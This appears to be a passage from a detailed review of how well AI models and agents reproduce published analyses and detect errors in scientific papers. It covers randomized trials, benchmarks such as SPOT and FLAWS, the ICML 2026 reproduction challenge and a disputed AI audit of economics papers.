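| Reproduced the chosen results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them, if successful | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
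| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Proposed at least one good robustness check | 100% | 100% | 83% |
| Proposed two | 88% | 86% | 63% |
| Ran at least one good robustness check | 94% | 94% | 57% |
| Ran two | 79% | 80% | 46% |

Brodeur and colleagues also estimated the differences after adjusting for team size, academic rank, type of attendance, and the event and software (which together determined the paper). Brackets show 95% confidence intervals, and differences between percentages are in percentage points.

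| Outcome | AI-assisted compared with human-only | AI-led compared with human-only |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduced the results | −1.8 (−14.4 to 10.7) | −59.3 (−77.3 to −41.3) |
| Minor errors found | 0.31 (−0.46 to 1.08) | −0.33 (−1.03 to 0.37) |
| Major errors found | −1.02 (−1.74 to −0.30) | −1.34 (−2.02 to −0.66) |
| Proposed at least one good check | −0.9 (−6.3 to 4.6) | −16.7 (−30.2 to −3.1) |
| Proposed two | −1.4 (−22.0 to 19.1) | −25.0 (−46.3 to −3.7) |
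| Ran at least one good check | −3.2 (−15.5 to 9.0) | −32.3 (−51.8 to −12.7) |
| Ran two | −0.9 (−23.3 to 21.6) | −29.0 (−54.0 to −4.0) |

The AI-led teams did worse on everything except minor errors, where the difference could be due to chance. The AI-assisted teams differed clearly from the human-only teams only in major errors. ChatGPT could raise the reproduction rate only slightly, since 94% of teams succeeded without it. Some of the other intervals are wide enough to allow for a real benefit or a real harm.

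The gap in major errors is large, but its size is uncertain. It is only just statistically significant without the adjustments (p = 0.049, versus p = 0.006 after adjusting). The counts also varied a lot among the human-only teams, so a few very successful teams may account for much of the gap.

All three groups missed most of the known errors in their papers, and teams missed 85% on average. A rough calculation from the adjusted differences gives about 78% for human-only teams, 82% for AI-assisted teams and 93% for AI-led teams. The difference of about 4 points between the first two could easily be due to chance. That gap may look so much smaller here because this measure counts major and minor errors together. Although human-only teams did best, their miss rate is a reason not to describe them as good at finding errors.

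### Why ChatGPT might make people miss major errors

The trial measured how many errors the teams found, but not how they searched for them. The explanations are therefore tentative, and the data support some better than others.

An earlier version of the study, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility* (2025), raised the possibility that teams relied too much on ChatGPT and may have followed its suggestions without looking further. In that version, the AI-assisted teams that sent ChatGPT fewer messages found more errors, which fits this idea. In the 2026 version, the teams that sent fewer messages found fewer errors, though none of these later differences is statistically significant at the 5% level. The teams also chose how much to use ChatGPT. The number of messages therefore provides no real evidence of over-reliance.

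The error counts also changed between the versions. Human-only teams found more minor errors than AI-assisted teams in the 2025 version (1.42 against 0.94) but fewer in the 2026 version. They found more major errors in both versions (1.36 against 0.63 in 2025 and 1.70 against 0.74 in 2026), which makes that result more believable than any about minor errors.

AI-assisted teams found about as many data preparation errors, such as wrongly defined variables, as human-only teams did. The largest gap was in errors in the regression analysis, where AI-assisted teams found 0.60 fewer per team (−1.26 to 0.06). These errors include code that uses different control variables from those in the paper. Noticing such a mismatch requires comparing the paper's description with the code, and people may do less of that when ChatGPT summarises both. This explanation is speculative, because the difference could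 be due to chance and nobody recorded how much of the code each person read.

Brodeur and colleagues also suggest that researchers who are proud of their coding may have worked harder in the human-only teams, while those with ChatGPT may have felt less responsible for the result. The AI-assisted researchers also had less coding experience, with an average of 8.0 years compared with 9.4 for the human-only researchers. Random assignment can produce a gap of that size by chance, but the analysis adjusted for academic rank and not for years of coding, so the gap may have contributed.

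Human-only teams using Stata found significantly more major errors than all other groups. In the 2025 version, human-only teams had an advantage over AI-assisted teams only among Stata users. The Stata and R teams worked on different papers, so the difference may come from the papers rather than from how well ChatGPT handles each language.

In April 2025, Brodeur and colleagues held focus groups with 25 of the participants. AI-assisted participants said they had used ChatGPT for small jobs, such as finding files and writing routine code, and had made the main decisions themselves. If so, simple over-reliance is a less convincing explanation. They also said that ChatGPT had made them faster, although the measured times show no such gain. The participants already knew the main results by then, and their memories of work done months earlier may be no more accurate than their impressions of speed.

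### A trial with a 2026 agent

Nadgir and colleagues tested a much newer system, GPT-5.4 in Codex CLI. Five of the study's authors, all with master's degrees in data science, tried to reproduce one result from each of 20 papers. The papers came from social science and from machine learning, where the team drew on a list of award winners. Each person worked on ten papers in a random order, five with the agent and five without. Each of the 50 sessions was limited to three hours. Without the agent, people could search the web but not use generative AI.

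Sessions without the agent lasted 2.11 times as long as sessions with it. The reported standard error implies a 95% interval of very roughly 1.6 to 2.7. The true ratio is probably higher than the estimate, because five of the 25 sessions without the agent reached the time limit before producing a result, and none of the 25 with the agent did.

In 19 of the agent's 25 sessions, it did all the work after a person had started it. In the other six, people made small suggestions, clarified the task, approved a new approach or corrected a major mistake. People found the agent useful for setting up the software in all 25 sessions and for running the code in 23. It fully or partly overcame all but 2 of the 114 obstacles it met, while people working alone left 11 of their 60 unresolved.

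The exact size of the speed-up is very uncertain because there were only five participants, all of them co-authors who knew when they had the agent. It is more certain that the agent sped up the work, because the sessions without it were much longer and it finished most of its own sessions alone.

ChatGPT saved no time in 2024. Brodeur and colleagues' participants had chosen software they already knew, and their papers' code needed only small changes, so there was little setup to speed up. ChatGPT could also run only Python itself, whereas the original programs were in Stata and R. Codex CLI could install software, run the code in its original language and fix what failed.

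### A matching number and a correct analysis

Nadgir and colleagues did not check whether the reproduced results were correct or ask anyone to look for errors in the analysis. Their finding is therefore compatible with the lower error detection in the 2024 trial, because a checker can reproduce the published number faster and still be less likely to notice that the analysis behind it is wrong.

In the invented tutoring study, an agent might reproduce the published gain in 20 minutes instead of 45, and the checker would have no obvious reason to open the program and find the swapped labels. Someone who spends the 45 minutes getting the program to run may notice them while looking for a broken file path. Nadgir and colleagues acknowledge that manual work gives people a better understanding of the code, the data and the paper, which their measure of speed leaves out.

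People could also find more errors if they spent the time saved reading the code. Neither trial tested this. Brodeur and colleagues' teams could leave once they thought they had finished, and Nadgir and colleagues' sessions had no second task to fill the extra time.

### Which of the 2024 results are out of date

The 37% reproduction rate is out of date as a measure of what AI can do. The trial used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are more than two years old. The best newer agents can rerun most released code on their own, including social-science packages like those in the trial.

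Brodeur and colleagues regard the 37% result of their AI-led condition as a lower bound on what a better system could achieve, and this has turned out to be right. They also call the condition "autonomous", which is less accurate, since people wrote the prompts, fixed file paths and ran code locally. An unaided 2024 model might have done worse.

They also argue that even a 37% success rate could make a first automated pass worthwhile, because reproducing a paper costs an average of about $365 at ten leading economics journals. This argument applies best to the papers that the AI-led teams reproduced successfully. The organisers had already reproduced every selected result, so all 22 failures among the 35 AI-led teams were false alarms, and an editor would still have had to send those papers to a person. With current agents, far fewer papers would need this second check.

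The finding about major errors is harder to update. Higher scores on CORE-Bench cannot overturn it, because that benchmark does not test whether agents can find mistakes in the code. A newer model may spot more errors and point them out to its user. It may also be right so often that people stop checking its work and overlook the errors it misses. Researchers could find out which effect is larger by repeating the 2024 trial with a current agent, again using papers with unpublished errors, and recording which parts of the code people read themselves.

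## Tests in which the errors are known

Brodeur and colleagues could tell how many errors their teams missed because they already knew of errors in each paper. To build a test like this, researchers can collect papers whose authors later admitted a mistake, or insert mistakes into papers that seem sound. Collected errors are real, but they are slow to gather, and a paper may contain others that nobody has noticed. Planted errors take little work and the tester knows exactly where they are, but they may not resemble the mistakes that scientists make. The main tests of both kinds are reading checks, in which a model sees the paper but not its code or data.

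### Mistakes that authors admitted

The best-known collection of real errors is SPOT, which Son, Hong and colleagues (2025) introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*. It contains 83 papers with 91 errors. The team started from papers that authors had withdrawn from arXiv, a website where researchers post manuscripts, and from reader comments on PubPeer, a site for criticising published papers. It kept an error only under these conditions:

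- The comment or withdrawal notice pointed to a specific place in the paper.
- A reader could see the error in the paper itself, without code, data or other papers.
- The authors had acknowledged the mistake.
- The paper dated from 2024 or later, so that models were less likely to have seen it in training.

Of the 91 errors, 59 led to a published correction and 32 to a retraction.

Each model received a paper's text and images and listed the errors it could find, with their locations. A flag counted as correct only if its location matched the answer key and another model confirmed that it described the same error as the key. OpenAI's o3 did best of the ten models, finding 21.1% of the known errors (recall), but only 6.1% of its flags were correct (precision). Gemini 2.5 Pro had the second-highest recall, at 10.1%.

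The measured precision would be too low if the models had also found real errors that were missing from the key. Experts checked the flags on a few papers and found only one such error, a surface area given in square centimetres instead of square metres.

Son and colleagues ran each model eight times and report that the models rarely found the same errors again. By a slightly different count, a single run of o3 found 18.4% of the errors on average, and four runs together found 37.8%. Four runs would have found only 18.4% if o3 had found the same errors every time, and about 56% if every error had had the same 18.4% chance of being found in each run. So o3 probably found some errors fairly regularly and others only by luck.

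Results also varied by type of error. In four runs, o3 found 62.6% of the mistakes in equations and proofs but none of the duplicated figures. GPT-4.1 found 44.4% of the duplicated figures and less than 5% of the mistakes in equations and proofs.

### A 2026 model on part of SPOT

These scores are from early 2025. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a newer model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the 26 SPOT papers in mathematics and computer science with errors in equations or proofs. The model found 16 of the 29 errors (55.2%) in a single pass and 26 of them (89.7%) when used inside Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT).

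PAT works in three steps:

1. One agent divides the paper into parts, such as theory and experiments, and assigns more computing to the difficult parts.
2. Other agents each check one part in depth, with the whole paper available for context.
3. A final agent merges their reports, removes duplicates and searches the web to catch invented theorems or references.

In a paper on Banach spaces (a topic in pure mathematics), the single pass accepted a false claim, which PAT disproved by constructing a counterexample.

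Jayaram and colleagues list these results next to SPOT's original 21.1%, which makes the progress look larger than it was. The 21.1% covers all types of error, including the duplicated figures that o3 never found. o3's recall was already 34.6% on the 48 SPOT errors that a reader can find from the text alone. The new test also used a more lenient grader, which accepted any logically equivalent description, though a person checked every grade. The withdrawal notices may also have been in the newer model's training data. The difference between 55.2% and 89.7% is still good evidence that a careful procedure helps, because both results came from the same model, papers and grader.

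The test does not report precision. Jayaram and colleagues explain why precision matters with a hypothetical model that lists ten problems per run, with a 10% chance that one of them is a critical error. Someone who ran it ten times would have to read about 100 flags to find one critical error. PAT's last step should remove some of the false flags, but it does not remove them all. Authors who tried an earlier version often complained that it called correct proofs wrong.

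Those authors were submitting papers to ICML or to STOC, a conference on theoretical computer science. PAT reviewed more than 4,700 submissions before the deadlines. Among the authors who answered a survey, 35.4% at ICML and 11.6% at STOC said PAT had found a theoretical error that took over an hour to fix. These errors could not have been in any model's training data, because the papers were new. But only 857 authors responded, and there was no answer key, so nobody knows how many errors PAT missed.

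### Errors written into machine-learning papers

Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, automated the planting of errors. Their benchmark has 713 altered papers, all from ICML 2025:

1. A language model reads a paper and lists its main claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrites one or more passages so that the claim no longer holds. The new text has to be coherent, and a reader must be able to detect the error from the text alone.
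3. A fresh copy of the same model looks for the error. The testers discard any error that it finds or judges too easy.
4. The model under test reads the altered paper as a PDF and returns up to ten suspicious passages, with the most serious first.

The tested model succeeds if at least one of its passages has a similarity above 0.5 to a passage that the error affects. The similarity is 1 − d/n, where d is the number of words that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one passage into the other, and n is the number of words in the longer passage. For example, two 20-word passages that differ in six words have a similarity of 1 − 6/20 = 0.7. A judge can also accept a passage that the formula rejects. This scoring agreed with human graders in 246 of 253 cases. It measures only whether the model found the right place, so a model can succeed without explaining what is wrong there.

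GPT-5 was the best of five models. When models could return up to ten passages per paper, at least one of GPT-5's was right for 39.1% of the papers, compared with 21.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5's top choice was right for only 9.0%. GPT-5 returned about twice as many passages as Gemini, which gave it more chances to be right.

These scores are low partly because FLAWS filters out easy errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 planted the errors, and only 39% of Gemini's and 7% of GPT-5's passed the filters. GPT-5 found 30.9% of its own remaining errors in the main test, although it had missed all of them in step 3. The final scoring was more lenient than the filter, but chance probably also contributed, as it did in o3's runs on SPOT. Every paper in FLAWS contains a planted error, so the benchmark can't measure how often a model reports an error in a sound paper.

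### Clinical trials with planted errors

The highest scores come from medicine. In October 2026, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California posted the preprint *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials*. According to GeekWeek, a Polish news site, the team built on a 2008 experiment in which 607 reviewers assessed three papers on clinical trials without knowing that the papers contained planted errors, such as a faulty procedure for randomly assigning patients.

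The human reviewers had found 27% of the errors. Rust's team gave the papers to 15 language models, none of them specially trained to review medical papers. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, GPT-6.1 Sol 94% and GPT-6 Luna 86%, and even the weakest model found more than half. The average review took between 1.4 and 16.3 minutes, depending on the model.

Three old papers are a small sample, and a model that remembered the originals might notice what had changed. The team therefore repeated the test without internet access on 58 trials published in 2026, most of them after the models' training had ended. The best result was 99%, so memory of the original papers can't explain most of the models' success.

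The comparison with people is weaker. Nobody asked the 2008 reviewers to list every flaw, so many may have stopped once they found one serious enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, who co-wrote *FLAWS*, called the comparison somewhat unfair because a model doesn't stop at the first serious flaw. The models could also apply today's standards for clinical trials, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008. These differences make the gap of 69 percentage points hard to interpret, but they do not lower the models' own scores. A fair human score might still be well below 96%, since Brodeur and colleagues asked their teams to list errors and the teams missed most of them.

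Rust's team also measured false alarms. On papers without planted errors, the models reported flaws in 14% to 29% of cases. They criticised unaltered papers from leading medical journals, most often because the conclusions went beyond the results. Some of these flaws may be real, since published papers can contain errors that nobody planted, so the true rate of false alarms may be lower.

### What an alarm means when errors are rare

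Suppose 100 of 1,000 papers contain a serious error, and a checker flags 90% of these papers and 10% of the sound ones. It correctly flags 90 papers and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound ones. Its precision is therefore 50%, even though its detection and false-alarm rates both look good.

In general, if p is the share of papers with a serious error, r the recall and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = r × p / (r × p + f × (1 − p)).

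For the same checker, the formula gives:

| Papers with a serious error, out of 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 50 | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 10 | 9 | 99 | 8% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 99.8 | 2% |

Nobody knows which row describes the real literature. The bottom row matches the share of papers that journals retract, which is at least 0.2% according to FQxI's *The AI Paper Proofers*. Ivan Oransky, who co-founded a database of retractions, has estimated that the share should be about 2%. Akst's *More Than 1 Percent of Clinical Trial Reports Appear Flawed* describes how the anaesthetist John Carlisle screened 5,087 papers on clinical trials. About 80 (1.6%) raised concern, and more than half of those very likely had errors in key data. Serious errors that would not lead to a retraction are probably more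 common. A separate question is how many errors of any kind papers contain. Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) studied this in *To Err Is Human* by using a language model to count mistakes in published AI papers.

At a base rate of 2%, a checker with 90% recall would need a false-alarm rate of about 1.8% for half of its alarms to be right. The alarm rates from the clinical-trial study, 14% to 29%, are much higher. If they refer to whole papers and all of those alarms were false, a checker with 96% recall would have a precision of only 6% to 12%.

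Whether that is good enough depends on how people use the reported errors. An author can dismiss a mistaken comment in a few minutes and may be glad to read ten such comments to find one real error, but an editor could not reasonably reject papers on such evidence.

A pass is more reliable. In the row with 20 errors, the checker passes 884 papers, and only two of them contain a serious error. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a serious error from 2% to about 0.2%. But this holds only if the checker finds 90% of natural errors, and a test with planted errors can't establish that.

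### Planted errors compared with natural ones

When a tester plants an error in a paper, the rest of the text still fits the correct version. For example, if the tester changes the maths gain in the tutoring paper's abstract from 8 points to 18, the table still gives 8, and a careful reader can notice the conflict. The natural error in that paper, the swapped labels, leaves no such conflict, because the authors wrote the whole paper around the wrong result.

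Xi and colleagues reduced this problem by changing several passages together and discarding the errors that a model found. This may partly explain why scores on FLAWS are so much lower than on the clinical trials, although the models tested on FLAWS are also about a year older. Clinical trials are probably also easier to check, because they follow strict, standard methods and a checker can compare them against a known list of requirements.

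Natural flaws in trials seem harder to find. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* (November 2025) tested models against CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised trials. The models recognised items that papers had reported well, but they did not reliably detect missing information or flawed methods. Some of the contrast with Rust's results may come from better models since then rather than easier errors. The obvious next test is to give current models trials with natural flaws that experts have confirmed.

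Collections of natural errors are also biased, because they contain only errors that somebody noticed. Recall on retracted papers therefore probably overestimates recall on undiscovered errors.

Well-known errors also often end up in training data. USAf's *AI tools are spotting errors in research papers* (2025) describes a study that caused worldwide alarm about flame retardants in black plastic kitchen utensils. An arithmetic error had made the level of one chemical seem to exceed the safe limit, when it was a tenth of the limit. Researchers soon showed that an AI model could have spotted the mistake in seconds, but by then they knew there was a mistake to look for. A model may pass the same test today only because its training data included the news coverage.

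SPOT uses only papers from 2024 onwards, which reduced this risk for the models of early 2025 but offers little protection with newer ones. Zhang and Abernethy (2025) also tested models on papers withdrawn from arXiv. Their test has a further problem, because withdrawal notices often don't identify the exact error, as Xi and colleagues point out.

The failures on SPOT suggest that errors requiring specialist knowledge are among the hardest natural errors for a reading check to catch. One mathematics paper had a gap in the proofs of two main theorems, but o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro objected only to the one section that the gap did not affect. In that section, o3 objected to a correct use of a theorem that rarely appears online in that context.

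Other errors require a checker to connect distant parts of a paper, and a model that fails to do so can also raise false alarms. In a chemistry paper, o3 reported a contradiction between an ideal acid concentration of 0.006 to 0.016 moles per litre and the 0.2 moles per litre used in the experiment. The lower range was for the final mixture, and the higher value was for the acid before mixing. Newer models may handle such cases better. It is less clear whether they have improved at detecting duplicated figures, since Jayaram and colleagues left those out of their test.

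Neither SPOT nor FLAWS covers errors that can't be detected from the paper alone. Son and colleagues excluded any error that a reader could confirm only with outside data or code, and Xi and colleagues told their models to plant only errors that can be detected from the text. A checker could therefore score 100% on both benchmarks and still miss the line in Christensen and Timmins's program that miscoded people's race.

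## Audits of published papers without an answer key

Tests with known errors measure how many of those errors a checker finds, but they can't show how many errors the published literature contains. To estimate that, several groups have run automated checkers on ordinary papers whose errors nobody had listed beforehand. People then have to check whether the reported errors are real, and they usually check only a small share.

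### Reproducing papers from a whole conference

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing papers, invited the public to point coding agents at the papers accepted for ICML 2026. Their guide for the agents, Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, sets out the work:

1. The agent reads the paper and picks out its major claims.
2. It uses the authors' code if they released any, and otherwise writes its own.
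3. For each claim that it can feasibly test, it runs at least one substantial experiment on a rented processor.
4. It publishes a logbook with a page for each claim, recording the commands, the output, the hardware and the scale of the test relative to the paper.

An automated judge then checked the published logbooks and decided which claims counted as verified. Each verdict therefore depends on both the agent that ran the experiment and the judge that assessed its logbook. The organisers read logbooks themselves before confirming the prizewinners, according to Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* (2026).

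In 19 days, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers, covering 35,908 claims. Abid, in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, reports these results:

| Result | Papers |
|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | 51% |
| Fully reproduced | 266 (12%) |
| At least one falsified or contested claim | 23% |
| Conflicting results from independent teams | 242 (11%) |

A paper can appear in several rows. At least 26% of the papers had neither a verified claim nor a falsified or contested one.

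A paper needs only one falsified claim to count towards the 23%, so a small rate of false alarms can produce a large share. If checks wrongly rejected 5% of true claims, independently of one another, 23% of papers with five claims each would have at least one "falsified" claim even if every claim were true. The 51% is just as sensitive, since an agent with a 13% chance of verifying each of five claims would verify at least one in half of the papers.

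The 242 papers with conflicting results are a reason not to rely on a single attempt. Results can conflict only when more than one team tried a paper, so the rate of disagreement among those papers must be at least 11%, and is probably higher. Agreement between teams is also weaker evidence than it looks if their agents used the same model and made the same mistake.

### What review of the falsifications found

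Some of the reported flaws were real. Abid lists four that reviewers confirmed:

- A theorem about robustness was flawed.
- A claim failed only late in a run, so short experiments had missed the counterexamples.
- The loss function (the quantity that training tries to reduce) differed between the paper's theory and its program.
- Padding tokens, the filler that makes texts equally long for processing, distorted an evaluation.

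Suppose 60 of every 100 tokens are padding, which the model always predicts correctly, and it gets half of the other 40 right. If the program counts the padding, it reports an accuracy of 80% instead of 50%. A rerun could still match the published number despite this mistake or the mismatched loss function, so these cases are encouraging evidence that people working with agents can find errors that a rerun can miss, like the swapped labels in the tutoring example.

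But review also disproved some of the claimed falsifications. The 23% is therefore the share of papers with a claimed falsification, and the share with false claims could be lower. It could also be higher, since the late counterexamples show that an agent can verify a false claim. Abid concludes that people are still needed to spot flawed assumptions, interpret long runs and assess non-numerical results. The organisers contacted authors, some of whom confirmed the findings and began to correct their papers.

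### Failed attempts that leave the claim open

Many of the remaining attempts were inconclusive because the authors had not released something the agent needed, or the agent ran a much smaller experiment than theirs. Participants had strong reasons to economise. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026* (2026), the announcement of the challenge, offered $20 of computing credit to each of the first 750 applicants. That probably pays for only a few hours on a data-centre chip, whereas RECLAIM allowed up to 96 hours for its most compute-intensive papers.

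The guide allowed a reduced or "toy" test only if the real one was unavailable or infeasible, and the agent had to label it and explain the obstacle. The agent could also replace a commercial model with an open one of a similar class, unless the model was the paper's own contribution. It had to record the replacement but did not have to label the test a toy.

Suppose a paper claims that a new training method raises a large language model's accuracy by 2 points. Different outcomes would bear on the claim in different ways:

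| What the agent reports | What this means for the claim |
|---|---|
| The training data are not public, so it could not run a test | Nothing |
| A model a hundredth of the size shows no gain | Little, since the gain may appear only in large models |
| A different large model shows no gain | The method may not work in general, but the published number may be right |
| The full experiment shows a gain of 0.1 points | Evidence against the claim, unless the agent made a mistake |
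| The authors' program tests the model on its own training examples | The published comparison is unsound, whatever the true gain |

Only the last outcome identifies an error that another person could confirm by opening the program. A total that combines all five as "not reproduced" is a very poor measure of how often papers are wrong.

The same caution applies to an audit by SAI Labs, whose agents tried to reproduce all 168 ICML 2026 papers chosen for talks (papers.cool's *ICML.2026* lists the same number). According to Qazinform's *AI uncovers decades-old mistakes in scientific papers*, the agents extracted each paper's main claims, downloaded the supporting material, reran experiments where they could and compared the results. Of the 92 papers with at least five testable claims, the agents reproduced "more than two" claims in 34 (37%) and over 80% of the claims in eight (9%).

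The threshold of "more than two" claims comes from Qazinform, a news agency, and remains unconfirmed. If correct, it is uneven, because three reproduced claims would be 60% of the claims in a paper with five but 20% in a paper with fifteen. The figure for the eight papers is easier to interpret because it uses a share. Many of the failures may have been the agents' own, as in RECLAIM, so the low rates do not show that most of these prominent papers are unreliable.

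Tracing a mismatch to its source can show which side is wrong. Qazinform also reports that the chemist Sebastian Pios had an AI model whose predicted boiling points consistently disagreed with a standard reference database. He first assumed that the model was wrong, but when he looked up the original measurements in the literature, he found that the errors were in the database.

### Counting mistakes by reading

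A reading check needs no code, data or rented processors, so missing material does not stop it. In December 2025, Bianchi and colleagues reported on a checker that cost less than $0.50 per paper. They applied it to 2,500 published papers: 1,600 from ICLR, 500 from NeurIPS and 400 from the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR). The checker looks only for objective mistakes, such as a wrong formula or a table that contradicts the text, and ignores novelty, experimental design and writing quality. It works in four steps:

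1. GPT-5 reads the paper and lists possible mistakes.
2. GPT-5 checks each one again in a separate pass and removes false alarms. It also marks a mistake as potentially substantive if it could change a result, alter its interpretation or seriously confuse a typical reader.
3. A smaller model, GPT-5-mini, sorts the mistakes by type.
4. GPT-5 proposes a correction if there is a safe one.

The checker reported an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper, and 54% of them were in mathematics or formulas. It reported at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% of the ICLR papers, 30.8% of the NeurIPS papers and 36.0% of the TMLR papers.

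Some of these mistakes are serious. One paper claimed that its neural network always gives different outputs for different graphs (networks of connected points). The checker flagged a step in the proof, and a human reviewer then showed that the theorem itself was false, using two graphs that each have two unconnected points. In one graph the points have the values 0 and 2, which the network turns into 1 and 3. In the other they have the values 1 and 3, which it turns into 0 and 2. The network pools the old and new values, so it ends up with 0, 1, 2 and 3 for both graphs and gives the same output. In another paper, one mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results.

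### How far to trust the count

To measure precision, Bianchi and colleagues drew 60 papers at random from those with at least one potentially substantive flag. They divided the papers among themselves, checked all 316 flags, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). This is far higher than o3's 6.1% precision on SPOT, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because a flag on SPOT had to match an error in the answer key, while any genuine mistake counted here, however small.

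The checker's false alarms mostly came from unusual notation or from errors in converting the PDF to text. In one case the conversion dropped a square root, and the checker reported the resulting formula as wrong. People could usually recognise such cases from the checker's explanation.

Recall is harder to measure on published papers because nobody knows all their mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues therefore planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers and ran the checker three times on each copy. It found 60.0% of them on average, with rates by type of mistake ranging from 53.8% for wrong cross-references to 66.7% for mathematics.

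These two figures allow a rough correction of the average count:

estimated mistakes per paper = reported mistakes × precision / recall = 4.66 × 0.832 / 0.60 ≈ 6.5.

The true number is uncertain, because precision was estimated on papers with at least one serious-looking flag and recall on planted mistakes. *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* also cautions that precision in a sample does not measure the prevalence of errors across all 2,500 papers.

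The share of papers with a mistake is even less certain. The checker flagged at least one possible mistake in 99.2% of papers, but its precision of 83.2% implies about 0.8 false flags per paper. If false flags were distributed randomly across papers, more than half of all error-free papers would get at least one.

The human reviewers and the checker also differed on which mistakes matter. Of the 263 confirmed mistakes, the checker marked 76 as substantive and the reviewers marked 86, but only 62 were marked by both. Most of the confirmed mistakes were minor by either standard.

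The suggested corrections were useful but incomplete. The checker proposed 207 corrections for 240 confirmed mistakes, and the reviewers accepted 157. The headline figure of 75.8% is the share of proposed corrections that the reviewers accepted, which amounts to only 65% of the mistakes.

### The rise from 3.8 to 5.9 mistakes

The average number of reported mistakes per NeurIPS paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025, an increase of 55%. It rose from 4.1 to 5.2 at ICLR between 2018 and 2025, and from 5.0 to 5.5 in TMLR between 2022–23 and 2025. Chatbots that can draft papers became widely available during this period and may have contributed to the increase, but Bianchi and colleagues did not record which authors had used AI, so their data cannot separate its effect from that of other changes.

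Longer files are one of those changes. NeurIPS began requiring authors to include appendices in the main PDF in 2024–25, which gave the checker more text in which to find mistakes. Bianchi and colleagues therefore repeated the NeurIPS analysis on the first ten pages alone. Both the number of mistakes and the share of papers with a potentially substantive mistake still rose, so the appendices cannot explain the whole increase. They may explain why the increase was so much larger at NeurIPS than at ICLR, which has generally asked for appendices in the same file throughout.

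The field also became much busier, with ICLR submissions rising from 1,013 in 2018 to 19,619 for 2026. Bianchi and colleagues suggest that authors now have to work faster and that reviewers have less time for each paper. Either change could let more mistakes through even if nobody used AI to write. Papers may also contain more mathematics than before, and most of the mistakes the checker reports are in mathematics.

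A change in the checker's performance could also look like a trend in the papers. If precision stayed the same but recall was 45% on the 2021 papers and 70% on the 2025 papers, the reported averages of 3.8 and 5.9 would both correspond to the same true number of mistakes. A change that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could account for part of the rise. Bianchi and colleagues measured only one precision and one recall for the whole period.

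Testing whether AI writing adds mistakes would require comparing papers written with and without AI, from the same year and of similar length and subject matter. People would then need to check whether the flagged mistakes were real, without knowing which papers had used AI.

### Asking authors about their own papers

Qazinform also reports a survey of 733 researchers who submitted papers to ICML 2026 and used Google's Paper Assistant Tool beforehand. Of these, 35% said the tool had found errors, and 31% said it had prompted them to run additional experiments.

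The 35% appears to be the result Jayaram and colleagues report for theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. If so, it excludes smaller mistakes that the tool found. The 31% shows that the feedback influenced the research as well as the text, but it doesn't measure whether the new experiments changed any conclusions.

Checking before publication has a practical advantage over auditing afterwards. The authors still have their data and programs, remember why they made each choice, and can correct a mistake without a public dispute.

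### A disputed audit in economics

A public dispute followed an audit of 138 papers by Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman, economists known for their estimates of inequality and support for taxing the very rich. An anonymous reader of an economics blog used AI to carry out the audit and posted the results on a website, *Errors in the research of Emmanuel Saez and Gabriel Zucman*. On 28 October 2026 the blog's co-author, the economist Tyler Cowen (2026), publicised the audit in a post with the same title and called for a "radical revaluation" of the two economists' work.

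Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each audited every paper without seeing the other's work. They recomputed the main numbers from the authors' files and, where possible, from original sources such as tax statistics. A third agent then tried to refute each reported problem, discarded those it refuted, and looked for problems both auditors had missed. It graded problems as major if they materially changed one of the paper's core numbers.

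The audit lists 2,035 problems, of which 147 are major. Pielke, who writes about science policy, reports that the auditor divided these 147 into 53 "major defects" and 94 "major contested choices", on which competent economists might differ. The auditor judged no problem severe enough to overturn a paper's core result. The main results usually kept their direction but often changed in size.

Zucman called the audit an "AI hit job" and pointed out that it appeared six days before Californians voted on a one-time tax on billionaires. According to *Proposición 40*, a column in the newspaper El Espectador, he also replied that many of the "errors" were methodological choices, that other economists had discussed the papers, and that later research had improved on them. The column adds that the Harvard economist Jason Furman used AI to examine the audit and found the audit itself biased.

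The timing doesn't affect whether a particular calculation is right. Zucman's objection about methodological choices is more important, and the way the auditor divided the major problems partly supports it. But the objection doesn't resolve the 53 alleged defects, which need checking one by one. EconoTimes' *AI Audit Project Flags 2,035 Issues in Research* (2026) notes that the website cites no independent review of the complete findings.

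### How a choice of method becomes an error

One of the audited papers estimates that the tax rate of the richest 1% of Americans has fallen by 13 percentage points since 1950. It assumes that shareholders pay all of the corporate tax. Government agencies assume that workers and other investors bear part of it, for example through lower wages. Under the agencies' rules, the audit estimates a fall of about 8 to 10 points.

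A simplified example with invented numbers shows why this assumption matters. Suppose the corporate tax on the top 1%'s shares equalled 20% of their income in 1950 and equals 7% today, and their other taxes have not changed. If shareholders bear all of the corporate tax, the top 1%'s tax rate has fallen by 13 points. If shareholders bear only 70% of it, the tax took 14% of the top 1%'s income in 1950 and takes 4.9% today, a fall of 9.1 points. Both calculations are correct, and the data cannot show which is better unless someone establishes who bears the tax.

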